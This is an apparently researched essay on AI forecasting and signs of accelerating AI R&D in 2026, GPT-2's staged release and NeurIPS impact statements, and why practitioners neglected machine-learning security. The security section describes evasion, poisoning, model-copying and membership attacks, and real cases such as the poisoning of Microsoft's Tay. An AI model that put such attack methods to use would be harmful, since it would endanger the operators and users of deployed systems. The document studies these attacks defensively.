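The share of the panel that a forecaster expects to choose "rapid" can differ from the probability she gives to rapid progress. Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 20 per cent chance. She expects 75 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 per cent to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. On average, she expects 23 per cent of the panel to choose it. Another forecaster who is certain that progress will not be rapid would give the same answer if he expected 23 per cent of the panel to misjudge it.

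After readers on an online forum pointed out the mistake, FRI corrected the white paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. FRI now writes that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. But that figure may still mix answers to two questions, because at least one respondent admitted answering as if FRI had asked for a probability, and others probably did the same.

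FRI had a sensible reason for the wording. It wanted to score the forecasts in 2030, and a vote of the panel would be easy to count even if people still disagreed about which scenario had come true. It could have asked for a plain probability as well. The scenarios were also a problem, because even in the slow one, AI could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and anyone who expected less had no lower option. Some critics found that scenario wildly optimistic, while some panellists thought it had already happened. With so much disagreement about what AI could already do, two people could give the same forecast and mean quite different things.

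Another dispute followed the panel's fifth round, in February 2026. FRI's summary presented superforecasters as the group that expected automated forecasting to advance fastest. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the full report told "a very different story".

In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a somewhat larger impact by 2040 than they had expected in mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of 264 people who took part both times. They predicted AI's impact on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals changed their forecasts little, and 11 per cent lowered theirs by more than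 a point.

The same round asked about AGI, which FRI defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The experts' median date was 2050, on the condition that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. Their median probability that this condition will be met was 80 per cent. Together, these forecasts imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (50 per cent times 80 per cent), and an even chance some years later. The superforecasters gave 2047, on the same condition.

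### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasts about AGI may take decades to check, but some shorter-term forecasts about AI can be checked already. In a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025, which the research group Epoch AI later analysed. These forecasters were unusually confident that AI would advance quickly, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts beside two of LEAP's.

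| What people forecast | Survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert baseline, end of 2025 | AI Digest | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics, end of 2025 | AI Digest | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs, end of 2025 | AI Digest | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security tasks, end of 2025 | AI Digest | 62% | 82% |
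| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming, 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | at least 33% |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

LEAP's experts underestimated how quickly AI would progress in programming and task length. They made their programming forecast in late 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, which equalled the experts' median forecast for 2030. The test had only 15 problems, so this score required just five correct answers, but the model still reached it about four years earlier than the experts expected. Before the survey had even ended, a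 single new model from Anthropic had made most of the progress in task length that they expected for the year.

The AI Digest forecasters did better at predicting benchmark scores, but those among them who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Their results are therefore weak grounds for trusting people who expect rapid progress. Skill at forecasting next year's scores seems to be little help in predicting when machines will match people at everything, and even less in predicting what happens afterwards. The benchmarks also leave out much of the work of AI research. RE-Bench tasks give clear, quick feedback, whereas researchers at a frontier company deal with very large codebases and many experiments at once.

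*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities AI needs for AI R&D are becoming harder to measure as they grow. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks may not reflect how much of this work AI has taken over, or whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. It proposes measuring both directly, which requires information from inside the companies.

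### Signs of the feedback loop in late 2026

Some of that information came out in the autumn of 2026, and it was contradictory. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal index of AI capability had risen steadily, and its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend. Google attributed that score to more computing power and organisational investment. AI could thus take over large parts of the work without speeding up the whole, as in the example of the project where someone still has to choose what to try.

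A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) summarises remarks to the Financial Times in which he called recursive self-improvement a significant factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The term there covered any way AI helps improve later versions of itself. Such help is compatible with a steady pace of progress, since it may only offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. His account still fits poorly with Google's earlier explanation, which left out AI's contribution. The two statements also served different purposes. A company may prefer to play down acceleration in a safety report, where faster progress could require stricter safeguards, and to emphasise it when explaining to a newspaper why it is catching up with its rivals.

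The strongest evidence for acceleration comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its research from the inside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI probably accounted for most of the speedup. METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone, concluded that on a naive extrapolation, fully automated self-improvement might be less than a year away.

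That goes well beyond the evidence. If progress doubled in speed and AI caused just over half of the increase, the pace without AI would have been almost 1.5 times the old one, so AI would have made research about a third faster. A single gain like that could come from a feedback loop that fades, and one year isn't enough to tell whether each gain is bringing the next one sooner. METR stressed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence might help other developers. Outsiders can therefore read METR's conclusion but can't check much of the reasoning behind it. This is a mild version of what some of Field's participants feared from companies that keep their best systems to themselves.

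OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, tracks how much its researchers use coding agents, how they spend their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. It describes the agents' performance as uneven. A laboratory could double its code changes and experiments, which are easy to count, and learn little more than before. OpenAI also followed its models' scores on a general capability index. This comes closer to measuring progress, but the scores alone don't show how much of a gain came from AI's help and how much from extra computing power.

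Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, is among the best-known researchers who expect a longer wait. According to Epoch AI, he differs from people with shorter timelines because he thinks benchmarks are a worse guide to how close AI is to doing people's jobs, not because he expects slower progress on them. On this view, the fast progress in the table is real, but AI still has most of the way to go before it can do those jobs. The revenue figures are some evidence against this argument, since customers were paying for AI much sooner than even enthusiastic forecasters had predicted, though $30 billion is a tiny share of what the world pays for human work.

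In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, ending in AI better than any human expert, at about 20 per cent. A year earlier, the experts in METR's pilot had given the same probability to a much smaller change, a threefold acceleration, over the same period.

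## Attempts to make researchers weigh harm before publishing

Researchers can say in a survey that AI safety deserves more priority without changing their own work. Two experiments tested whether they would go further. In 2019, OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 and released it in stages while looking for signs of misuse. In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to describe the harm their research might do. Both experiments show how AI researchers react when a precaution takes time or limits openness, though neither had much to do with a hard takeoff.

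### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text with realistic paragraphs. It published a paper about the model but released only a small version. It withheld the full version because of possible misuse, such as generating fake news. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt to such models. OpenAI did not start releasing progressively larger versions until May, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

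| Released in 2019 | Parameters (learned numbers) | Share of full size | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey at Cornell University, one of four institutions that studied GPT-2 in partnership with OpenAI. In earlier research at Cornell, 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists.

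OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but judged it too inaccurate to use alone. If GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of a million articles, and the detector caught 95 per cent of those but wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the human-written articles, it would flag 9,500 fakes and 49,500 genuine articles. About five in six flagged articles would therefore be genuine.

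By November OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had done it. Perhaps GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or the delay worked, or OpenAI missed the misuse. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Nine months of observing one model are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

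OpenAI was also more inclined to release the full model because its text was only slightly more convincing than the half-size model's. This comparison was sensible for a single release, since the half-size model was already public and only the added risk mattered. But a developer who always compares the next model with the last one could end up releasing something very dangerous through a series of steps that each seemed minor.

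Some researchers dismissed OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 as a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had also adopted staged release for a model called Grover, applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI got a lot of attention, but that doesn't show its worry was insincere. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay wouldn't help much because GPT-2 was too easy to replicate, but that the delay might set a useful precedent.

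She was right that others could replicate it. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times the size of the original. Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished a master's degree, had made an open-source replica by the end of that month. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was completing the staged release to give the field a full test case. Jack Clark, its policy director, had defended the experiment by arguing that if researchers ever built artificial general intelligence, they would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

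A few developers copied the practice. Hugging Face decided not to release the large version of a conversational model based on GPT-2, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator. Staged release worked less well for the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Its developer, Stability AI, first let people use the model only through a hosted service, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked the weights 12 days later. A delay also does little good if nobody uses it to study the model's effects. According to the same paper, serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, and no standard timetable exists.

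### The case for openness

Cohen's main objection was that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow research on countermeasures than to stop people copying it. Large language models were the best available tools for detecting text they had written, so people working on detection needed access to them. OpenAI partly conceded this when it gave detection as a reason for releasing the full model.

Openness also lets outsiders check developers' claims. If a company says its unreleased model is dangerous or safe, nobody else can repeat the tests. A company can invite auditors, as OpenAI did, but it chooses them and can stop inviting them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that auditors might fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral board decide who gets access.

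The argument about power seems to me the most serious, because secrecy does not affect everyone equally. OpenAI acknowledged that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release". A government or a large company can afford to replicate a model, but a student or a small charity usually can't. Withholding a model may therefore fail to stop the most powerful potential abusers while depriving the people who might expose or resist them. It also means fewer people benefit. Some open models can transfer what they learn in one language to another, which helps people whose languages have too little text to train a model from scratch.

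These arguments are strongest for findings and methods. They are weaker for the weights of a model that could do serious harm, because a developer can release a withheld model later but can't take back one that thousands of people have copied. The risk of releasing a model depends largely on whether defenders can use it as quickly as attackers. With GPT-2 they probably could, and the harm was cheap propaganda, so I think the critics had the better argument. They may not be right about a model that could help someone make a weapon.

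### What researchers said they wanted

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) report in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* on a survey they ran in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. They emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of the survey. Respondents were less cited than non-respondents and more likely to work at universities, though Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying sign of response bias.

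In the survey, 59 per cent of respondents agreed (20 per cent strongly and 39 per cent somewhat) that research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", meaning a strong norm or policy of serious, informed discussion about the ethical implications of publishing a piece of work. Support was higher among respondents who knew more about AI safety. Sixty-eight per cent of all respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority than it did, on a broad definition that included making systems more robust and trustworthy.

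Of the respondents, 84 per cent also thought that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model. Each person judged three of seven items, so each figure rests on roughly 225 answers. Most respondents' answers were compatible with OpenAI's earlier decision to describe GPT-2's methods but withhold the model. Respondents had little trust in Facebook or in the militaries of the countries where they worked, which gives some support to the worry about who controls closed models.

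### The NeurIPS impact statements

In 2020, NeurIPS required every submitted paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering possible social consequences "both positive and negative". The section didn't count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it did not apply to them. The organisers said they would not reject a paper because of this section alone.

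*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. About 10 per cent of papers effectively opted out, though the figure could be between 7 and 11 per cent depending on how one classes 74 ambiguous statements. A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 2 per cent of applications papers. It is slightly surprising that more theory papers didn't, since they were allowed to.

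Ashurst and colleagues compared the attention that statements gave to benefits and harms by counting synonyms of "positive", which appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms of "negative", which appeared 3.6 times. The measure is crude, as they acknowledged, because an author who hopes to improve healthcare may never use a synonym of "positive". Authors mostly wrote about problems that the field already recognised. In a separate sample of 300 statements that Ashurst and colleagues cite, 24 per cent discussed bias, 19 per cent privacy and 6 per cent effects on labour.

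*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers about writing broader impact statements. The great majority of those who had submitted papers spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than three-quarters believed that reviewers ignored it. Researchers who believed this had little reason to work hard on it. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued being made to think about consequences. The sample was small, and respondents volunteered through mailing lists and social media, so people with strong feelings may be overrepresented.

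Ethics review ran alongside the statements. According to the 2020 organisers, quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), 22 ethics reviewers examined 13 papers that had strong technical reviews but raised ethical concerns. Four were rejected and seven were accepted on conditions. The blog's Lance Fortnow pointed out that the criteria were not public. He saw "a fine line" between enforcing professional ethics and rejecting papers because one dislikes their questions or results.

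### The checklist that replaced them

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Authors instead had to answer a list of questions about their research practices, including whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society. They could answer "no" without being rejected for it. Any discussion of harm now counted towards the page limit, although NeurIPS added a page to make room.

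Once impact statements became optional, most authors left them out. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found statements in 768 of them, or 32.9 per cent. They also read 12 of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no discussion of social impact, but a sample that small can't rule out that the search missed statements in as many as a fifth of those papers. Even then, a little under half of the 2021 papers would have had a statement, compared with about 90 per cent the year before.

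They then read 231 of the statements closely. Only 26 proposed a way to reduce the harm they described, and only five papers had put one into practice. Many authors attributed the danger to malicious users, biased data or improper applications, which all seemed to be outside their control and often were. The inventor of a faster way to train neural networks can't do much about who uses it, but somebody who releases a face generator can choose what to release and on what terms.

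The organisers of the 2021 NeurIPS ethics review wanted it to be "educational, not prohibitive". *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The organisers accepted eight of those on conditions that the authors later met, and rejected one in the main track on ethical grounds. The flagging was inconsistent. Two separate committees assessed the same 882 papers, and one flagged 23 while the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Everyone had also missed some papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices, so the organisers had to search for them by keyword late in the process.

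### Why endorsement and practice differed

These studies are weak evidence that researchers supported precautions only until someone asked them to take one. Zhang and colleagues surveyed people and Liu and colleagues counted papers, but nobody matched the respondents to the papers. The survey question was also about research institutions and work with "some chance of adverse impact", whereas NeurIPS required a statement from everybody. A mathematician could want serious review of risky work and still believe that her own theorem carried no risk.

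The fall in statements from 2020 to 2021 is better evidence, because it shows what a similar group of authors did under two rules. Most wrote a paragraph when it was required, but most left it out when it was optional and took space from their results. I suspect many researchers would accept a rule that applied to everyone but would not make the sacrifice alone. The 2020 rule got them to write statements but could not ensure that the statements were thoughtful.

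Some researchers also think that social consequences are not their job. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, describe three beliefs behind this view: that a scientist's role is to build models that perform well, that it would be simpler to leave claims about society out of papers, and that harm is so hard to trace back to general research that practitioners should deal with it. They reply that researchers can do something about harm without having to do everything. This is fair, especially since many papers advertise social benefits that are as hard to predict as harms. But it doesn't settle how much a two-hour exercise could achieve at a submission deadline, when the research is finished and the authors badly want to publish it.

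### Rules and secrecy in 2025 and 2026

The 2021 compromise is still largely in place. The 2026 NeurIPS handbook requires authors to complete the checklist and consider possible harm, but not to include a section on broader impacts. ICML required an impact statement in 2025, but its template supplied a stock sentence for papers with no unusual consequences. ICLR, another leading conference, encouraged but did not require an ethics statement.

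NeurIPS also published a code of ethics in 2023. Under the code, authors who release a model with a high risk of misuse should include safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. They should also make code, weights and other details accessible so that outsiders can examine the work. These aims can conflict, and the code does not rank them. Volunteers still carry out ethics reviews, reading up to five papers each. Reviewers flagged 502 submissions in 2023, or 3.77 per cent, according to NeurIPS (2023).

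The conference has enforced its policy on authors' use of AI more strictly. In June 2026 NeurIPS (2026) announced that its track for position papers would reject 178 submissions, 18.4 per cent of the total, for breaking that policy. The organisers had software that could identify likely violations. They have no comparable test for whether an author has thought hard enough about harm, which may explain some of the difference in enforcement.

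Conference rules apply only to work that people submit, and frontier companies can keep their most important work private. Competition was already an obstacle in 2019, when OpenAI found it difficult to discuss publication norms with other developers because this meant "talking candidly about proprietary systems". Companies now have both safety and competitive reasons to withhold work, and outsiders often can't tell which matters more. For example, Anthropic cut evidence from METR's assessment because it might help other developers. The worry could be that a rival will catch up, which is a competitive reason, or that AI research will accelerate everywhere, which is a safety reason.

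OpenAI's motive for withholding GPT-2 was easier to judge. OpenAI said it was withholding the model because it could be misused, looked for misuse, found little and released the model. A company that was only protecting a commercial secret would have had no reason to do that.

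## Why practitioners left machine-learning systems undefended

In impact statements, many researchers blamed possible harm on malicious users, whom they could not control. The people who build and run machine-learning systems have more control, because they decide what data a system learns from, who may use it and how closely anyone watches it. Between 2020 and 2023, several research teams asked these practitioners how they dealt with attacks. Most took few measures specific to machine learning. Doubts about a hard takeoff can't explain this, because the attacks worked on systems that already existed, and researchers had been publishing them for more than a decade.

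### The attacks

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, as when a spammer rewords a message to get past a filter. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. Other attackers send a model many queries and use the answers to copy it, or to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data. (Stealing the model weights themselves usually takes an ordinary break-in.)

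According to Wikipedia's article on adversarial machine learning, the field that studies these attacks, an early demonstration came in January 2004, when John Graham-Cumming spoke at a spam conference about defeating a filter that used machine learning. By 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues had published *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* In 2013 researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misread an image, and by 2016 others had copied commercial models just by querying them.

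### How little practitioners did

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Most were in fields such as cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, so they should have been better prepared than average. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools (the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28). One security analyst, who worried mainly about phishing and malware, said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

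Individual practitioners gave similar answers. For *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed 83 of them, mostly in Europe, in the second half of 2020. About a quarter had never heard of any of the four attacks on the questionnaire, although each came with a short explanation. The true share is probably higher, because the invitation said the survey was about security, and only 94 of the 1,471 people who opened it finished it. The title quotes one practitioner but omits their explanation that the systems were mainly for research and not for use in products.

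In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues avoided that problem by not mentioning security when they recruited. They hired 21 data scientists and engineers through a freelancing website and interviewed each for about 80 minutes. Nearly half did not know about attacks on machine learning, and only one had put any defence in place. Their work ranged from speech recognition to military intelligence, but 21 freelancers can't represent the whole profession.

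Some systems had partial defenses. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports on interviews with 15 practitioners, eight of whom mentioned a measure that protects against attacks on machine learning. They had often adopted it for other reasons and didn't think of it as security. For example, a team that removes strange records from its training data to improve accuracy will also remove some crudely poisoned data.

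### Why they did so little

Few practitioners had learned about the attacks during their training. Only 30 per cent of the people Boenisch and colleagues surveyed had learned about machine-learning security at university, and people with higher degrees were no more aware of it. None of Mink and colleagues' interviewees had come across the subject in an online course. Three had encountered it at university, and each could name a threat, but none could describe a defence in detail. One interviewee considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields".

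Many of the security specialists whom Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed assumed that popular machine-learning software from companies such as Google and Facebook had already been hardened against attack. Some organisations that rented machine-learning services from a cloud provider likewise expected the provider to have secured them.

It was also often unclear who was responsible for defending machine-learning systems. Only one of Mink and colleagues' interviewees had a dedicated team for such attacks. Others assigned the job to web developers, the IT department or the company's owner. Unclear responsibility matters more for machine learning than for much other software, because one team may collect poisoned data, another may train a model on it, and a third may see the damage. Boenisch and colleagues' results were somewhat better. In most cases someone was responsible for securing the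 models, but in some cases, at companies of every size, nobody was.

*Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) reports that smaller organisations sometimes passed responsibility on to their users. The study drew on 17 interviews, mostly at start-ups and other companies with tight budgets, and covered responsible development in general, not security. Several companies declined to take part because they "don't do ML", though some of them advertised machine learning on their websites. A company that doesn't think it does machine learning is unlikely to appoint someone to protect its machine-learning systems.

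Customers and managers rarely asked for protection either. The project requirements that Mink and colleagues' interviewees received almost never included defences against these attacks. The exception was a defence contractor whose team saw attacks regularly, and he still had to persuade suppliers that the threat was real. Another interviewee had taken courses in ordinary security only because large clients wanted the certificates. He would presumably have taken one on machine-learning security if clients had asked for it, but Mink and colleagues knew of no such certificate.

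Finally, defences took money and time, and they were often disappointing. The defence contractor estimated that the necessary experts would cost millions of dollars a year. Another interviewee said his projects left "no time nor energy" for security. Many early defences stopped known attacks but failed once attackers adapted to them. Later defences came with mathematical guarantees but often made the model less accurate. Someone who worked on financial models said the bank would not accept lower accuracy because it would lose money.

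*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that even familiar security practices, such as rejecting invalid inputs and patching faults, are difficult with modern machine learning. A programmer can often fix an ordinary bug by changing a few lines of code, but a model's mistake may depend on millions of learned numbers, and retraining the model to remove one mistake can introduce others.

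Lack of knowledge is the easiest of these causes to fix, but probably not the most important. Almost two-thirds of Boenisch and colleagues' respondents rated securing their models as important or very important, but they knew no more about it than the rest. After hearing about the attacks, some of Mink and colleagues' interviewees wanted to learn more, while others still thought the subject was someone else's responsibility. Demand from customers or managers would help more, because a company that has to protect its models will also have to train people, put someone in charge and pay for tools.

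The history of ordinary software security supports this, because Microsoft made security routine only after an expensive attack. As Siva Kumar and colleagues recount, the Code Red worm exploited an error in a single line of Microsoft's server software in July 2001. The following January, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs, and its engineers then developed a routine for finding such bugs before release. By their account, the number of reported vulnerabilities fell by 45 per cent between Windows XP and Windows Vista, though Siva Kumar and colleagues all worked at Microsoft and other things also changed between those two products.

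### Was it reasonable to ignore rare attacks?

Machine learning had not suffered an attack as serious as the Code Red worm, and practitioners could argue that they were right to worry about other things. The best evidence for this comes from *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022). They surveyed 139 practitioners, 24 of whom said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. Only five described anything recognisable as an attack on machine learning, and two of those cases were image-recognition errors in driverless cars that may not have been deliberate. In another, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

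Grosse and colleagues also asked people why an attack was or wasn't relevant to them. The table shows how often people gave each of three common reasons for dismissing an attack.

| Reason for calling the attack irrelevant | Poisoning | Evasion | Finding out who was in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't reach the data or the model | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| It doesn't apply to this use | 9 | 10 | 10 |
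| Nobody would bother | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Number of people who gave an explanation | 51 | 49 | 45 |

Some of these are good reasons. It is hard for a stranger to poison or query a model that a hospital trains on its own clinical studies and that only its staff can use. Many of Mink and colleagues' interviewees forecast sales or estimated property values, and most people would gain nothing from attacking an internal sales forecast.

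Academic research also tended to exaggerate the danger. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about who could reach their data and models, then compared their answers with the access that the six most-studied attacks require. Researchers often assumed that an attacker could alter more of the training data, or send a model more queries, than companies allowed. But each of the six attacks was possible against some of the systems, and some versions needed little access.

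A company can also manage the risk without making its model harder to fool. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues for changing the system around a model and letting managers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A bank could, for instance, have a person check every large payment that its fraud model approves.

Suppose the model earns the bank $10 million a year, a defence would reduce that by 2 per cent, or $200,000, and a successful attack would cost $1 million. The defence is worth having only if it prevents more than one successful attack every five years. A manager who expects one every twenty years should leave the model as it is.

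The weakness of this argument is that few companies knew how often they were attacked. None of Mink and colleagues' interviewees monitored their models for attacks. Some harm would show up anyway, because a bank notices when fraud losses rise, even if it doesn't know how the fraudsters did it. But copying a model or extracting private data from it leaves the model intact, so the owner may never find out. The lack of known attacks is therefore fairly good evidence that evasion was not costing companies much, but very poor evidence about theft and privacy. The bank's calculation also leaves out harm to other people, such as customers whose data leak.

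Some practitioners had also misunderstood the threat they dismissed. One of Mink and colleagues' interviewees thought an attacker would have to break into his company's internal systems to fool its models, even though the company let outsiders query them. Another worked with sensitive financial data and trusted the security team to stop any attack. The team would not have stopped a dishonest client, who already had permission to query the model.

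Attacks also happened outside research, and Mink and colleagues list three known cases. Attackers poisoned the malware detector of VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, so that it flagged harmless ones. Others fooled the face recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, and impersonated its customers. In 2016 Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse within a day of its release. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought Tay might explain why organisations in their study feared poisoning more than any other attack.

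Ignoring the attacks was therefore reasonable for many internal systems but not for models that strangers could query or help to train, especially if the models held private data. Most of Mink and colleagues' interviewees had not made that distinction because they had never assessed the risk. In Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey, organisations that had experienced or expected a circumvention had more protective measures. This fits the Microsoft story, though organisations with better protection may also be better at noticing attacks. The AI scientists who met at Asilomar in 2009 had wanted security work to begin before there was evidence of criminals using AI, but a decade later many companies were still waiting for that evidence.

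### The gap between machine learning and safety engineering

Safety engineers have long had routine methods for anticipating and preventing accidents in aircraft, power stations and medical devices. Their discipline took shape around the Second World War, when military operators realised that many accidents came from avoidable design flaws. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues examined whether two of the discipline's methods could help machine-learning practitioners in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022).

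In the older method, failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists everything a system has to do and each way it could go wrong. The team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores. Suppose a shop's recommendation system might learn from fake reviews (severity 4, likelihood 7, difficulty 8) or reveal what individual customers bought (9, 2 and 9). The products are 224 and 162, so the team would deal with the fake reviews first. The scores are partly guesswork, and multiplying them can push a rare disaster down the list. But the team has at least considered the privacy leak, which most of Mink and colleagues' interviewees had not.

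The other method, system-theoretic process analysis, starts with the people and machines that control a system and the information they get back. The team then asks what would happen if a control action were wrong, late or missing. The method is well suited to finding failures in which every part works but the parts interact badly.

Rismani and colleagues described both methods to 30 practitioners at six companies, and concluded that the methods could help companies assess social and ethical risks in a more structured way. They also found that the industry's fast pace created serious obstacles. Martelaro and colleagues had been more pessimistic after an earlier study with eight participants. They found that existing methods could not readily handle machine learning, that teams had little incentive to use them, and that people underestimated the work involved. Everyone Rismani and colleagues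 interviewed already specialised in the ethical risks of machine learning, so engineers with a product to ship would probably be less enthusiastic.

A method also achieves little if people don't follow it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares a well-known 2016 list of technical problems in AI safety with what investigators found after real failures. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator was looking at her phone. Uber's managers could have reviewed how operators behaved, but according to the US National Transportation Safety Board they "rarely did so". The board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car did not detect a lorry in its path, and the board found that the driver had relied too heavily on Autopilot.

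Raji and Dobbe argue that AI safety researchers focus too much on the design of systems and too little on how people build, supervise and use them. A few cases can't show how common such failures are, and better object recognition might have prevented both crashes. But as in the security studies, Uber had a safeguard and nobody made sure that people used it.

Machine-learning engineers usually judge a model by its average performance on data similar to its training data, whereas safety engineers tend to worry about unusual conditions. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, gives an example of why this difference matters. A drone that had learned to race by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but after a small change to the track, human champions easily beat the drones.

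The committee observed that people may presume a new machine-learning system is reliable until it fails. It wanted manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used, and suggested advance reviews like those for medical experiments on people. It judged that current guidance on AI was not strict enough for systems that could injure someone, and called for new standards and tests.

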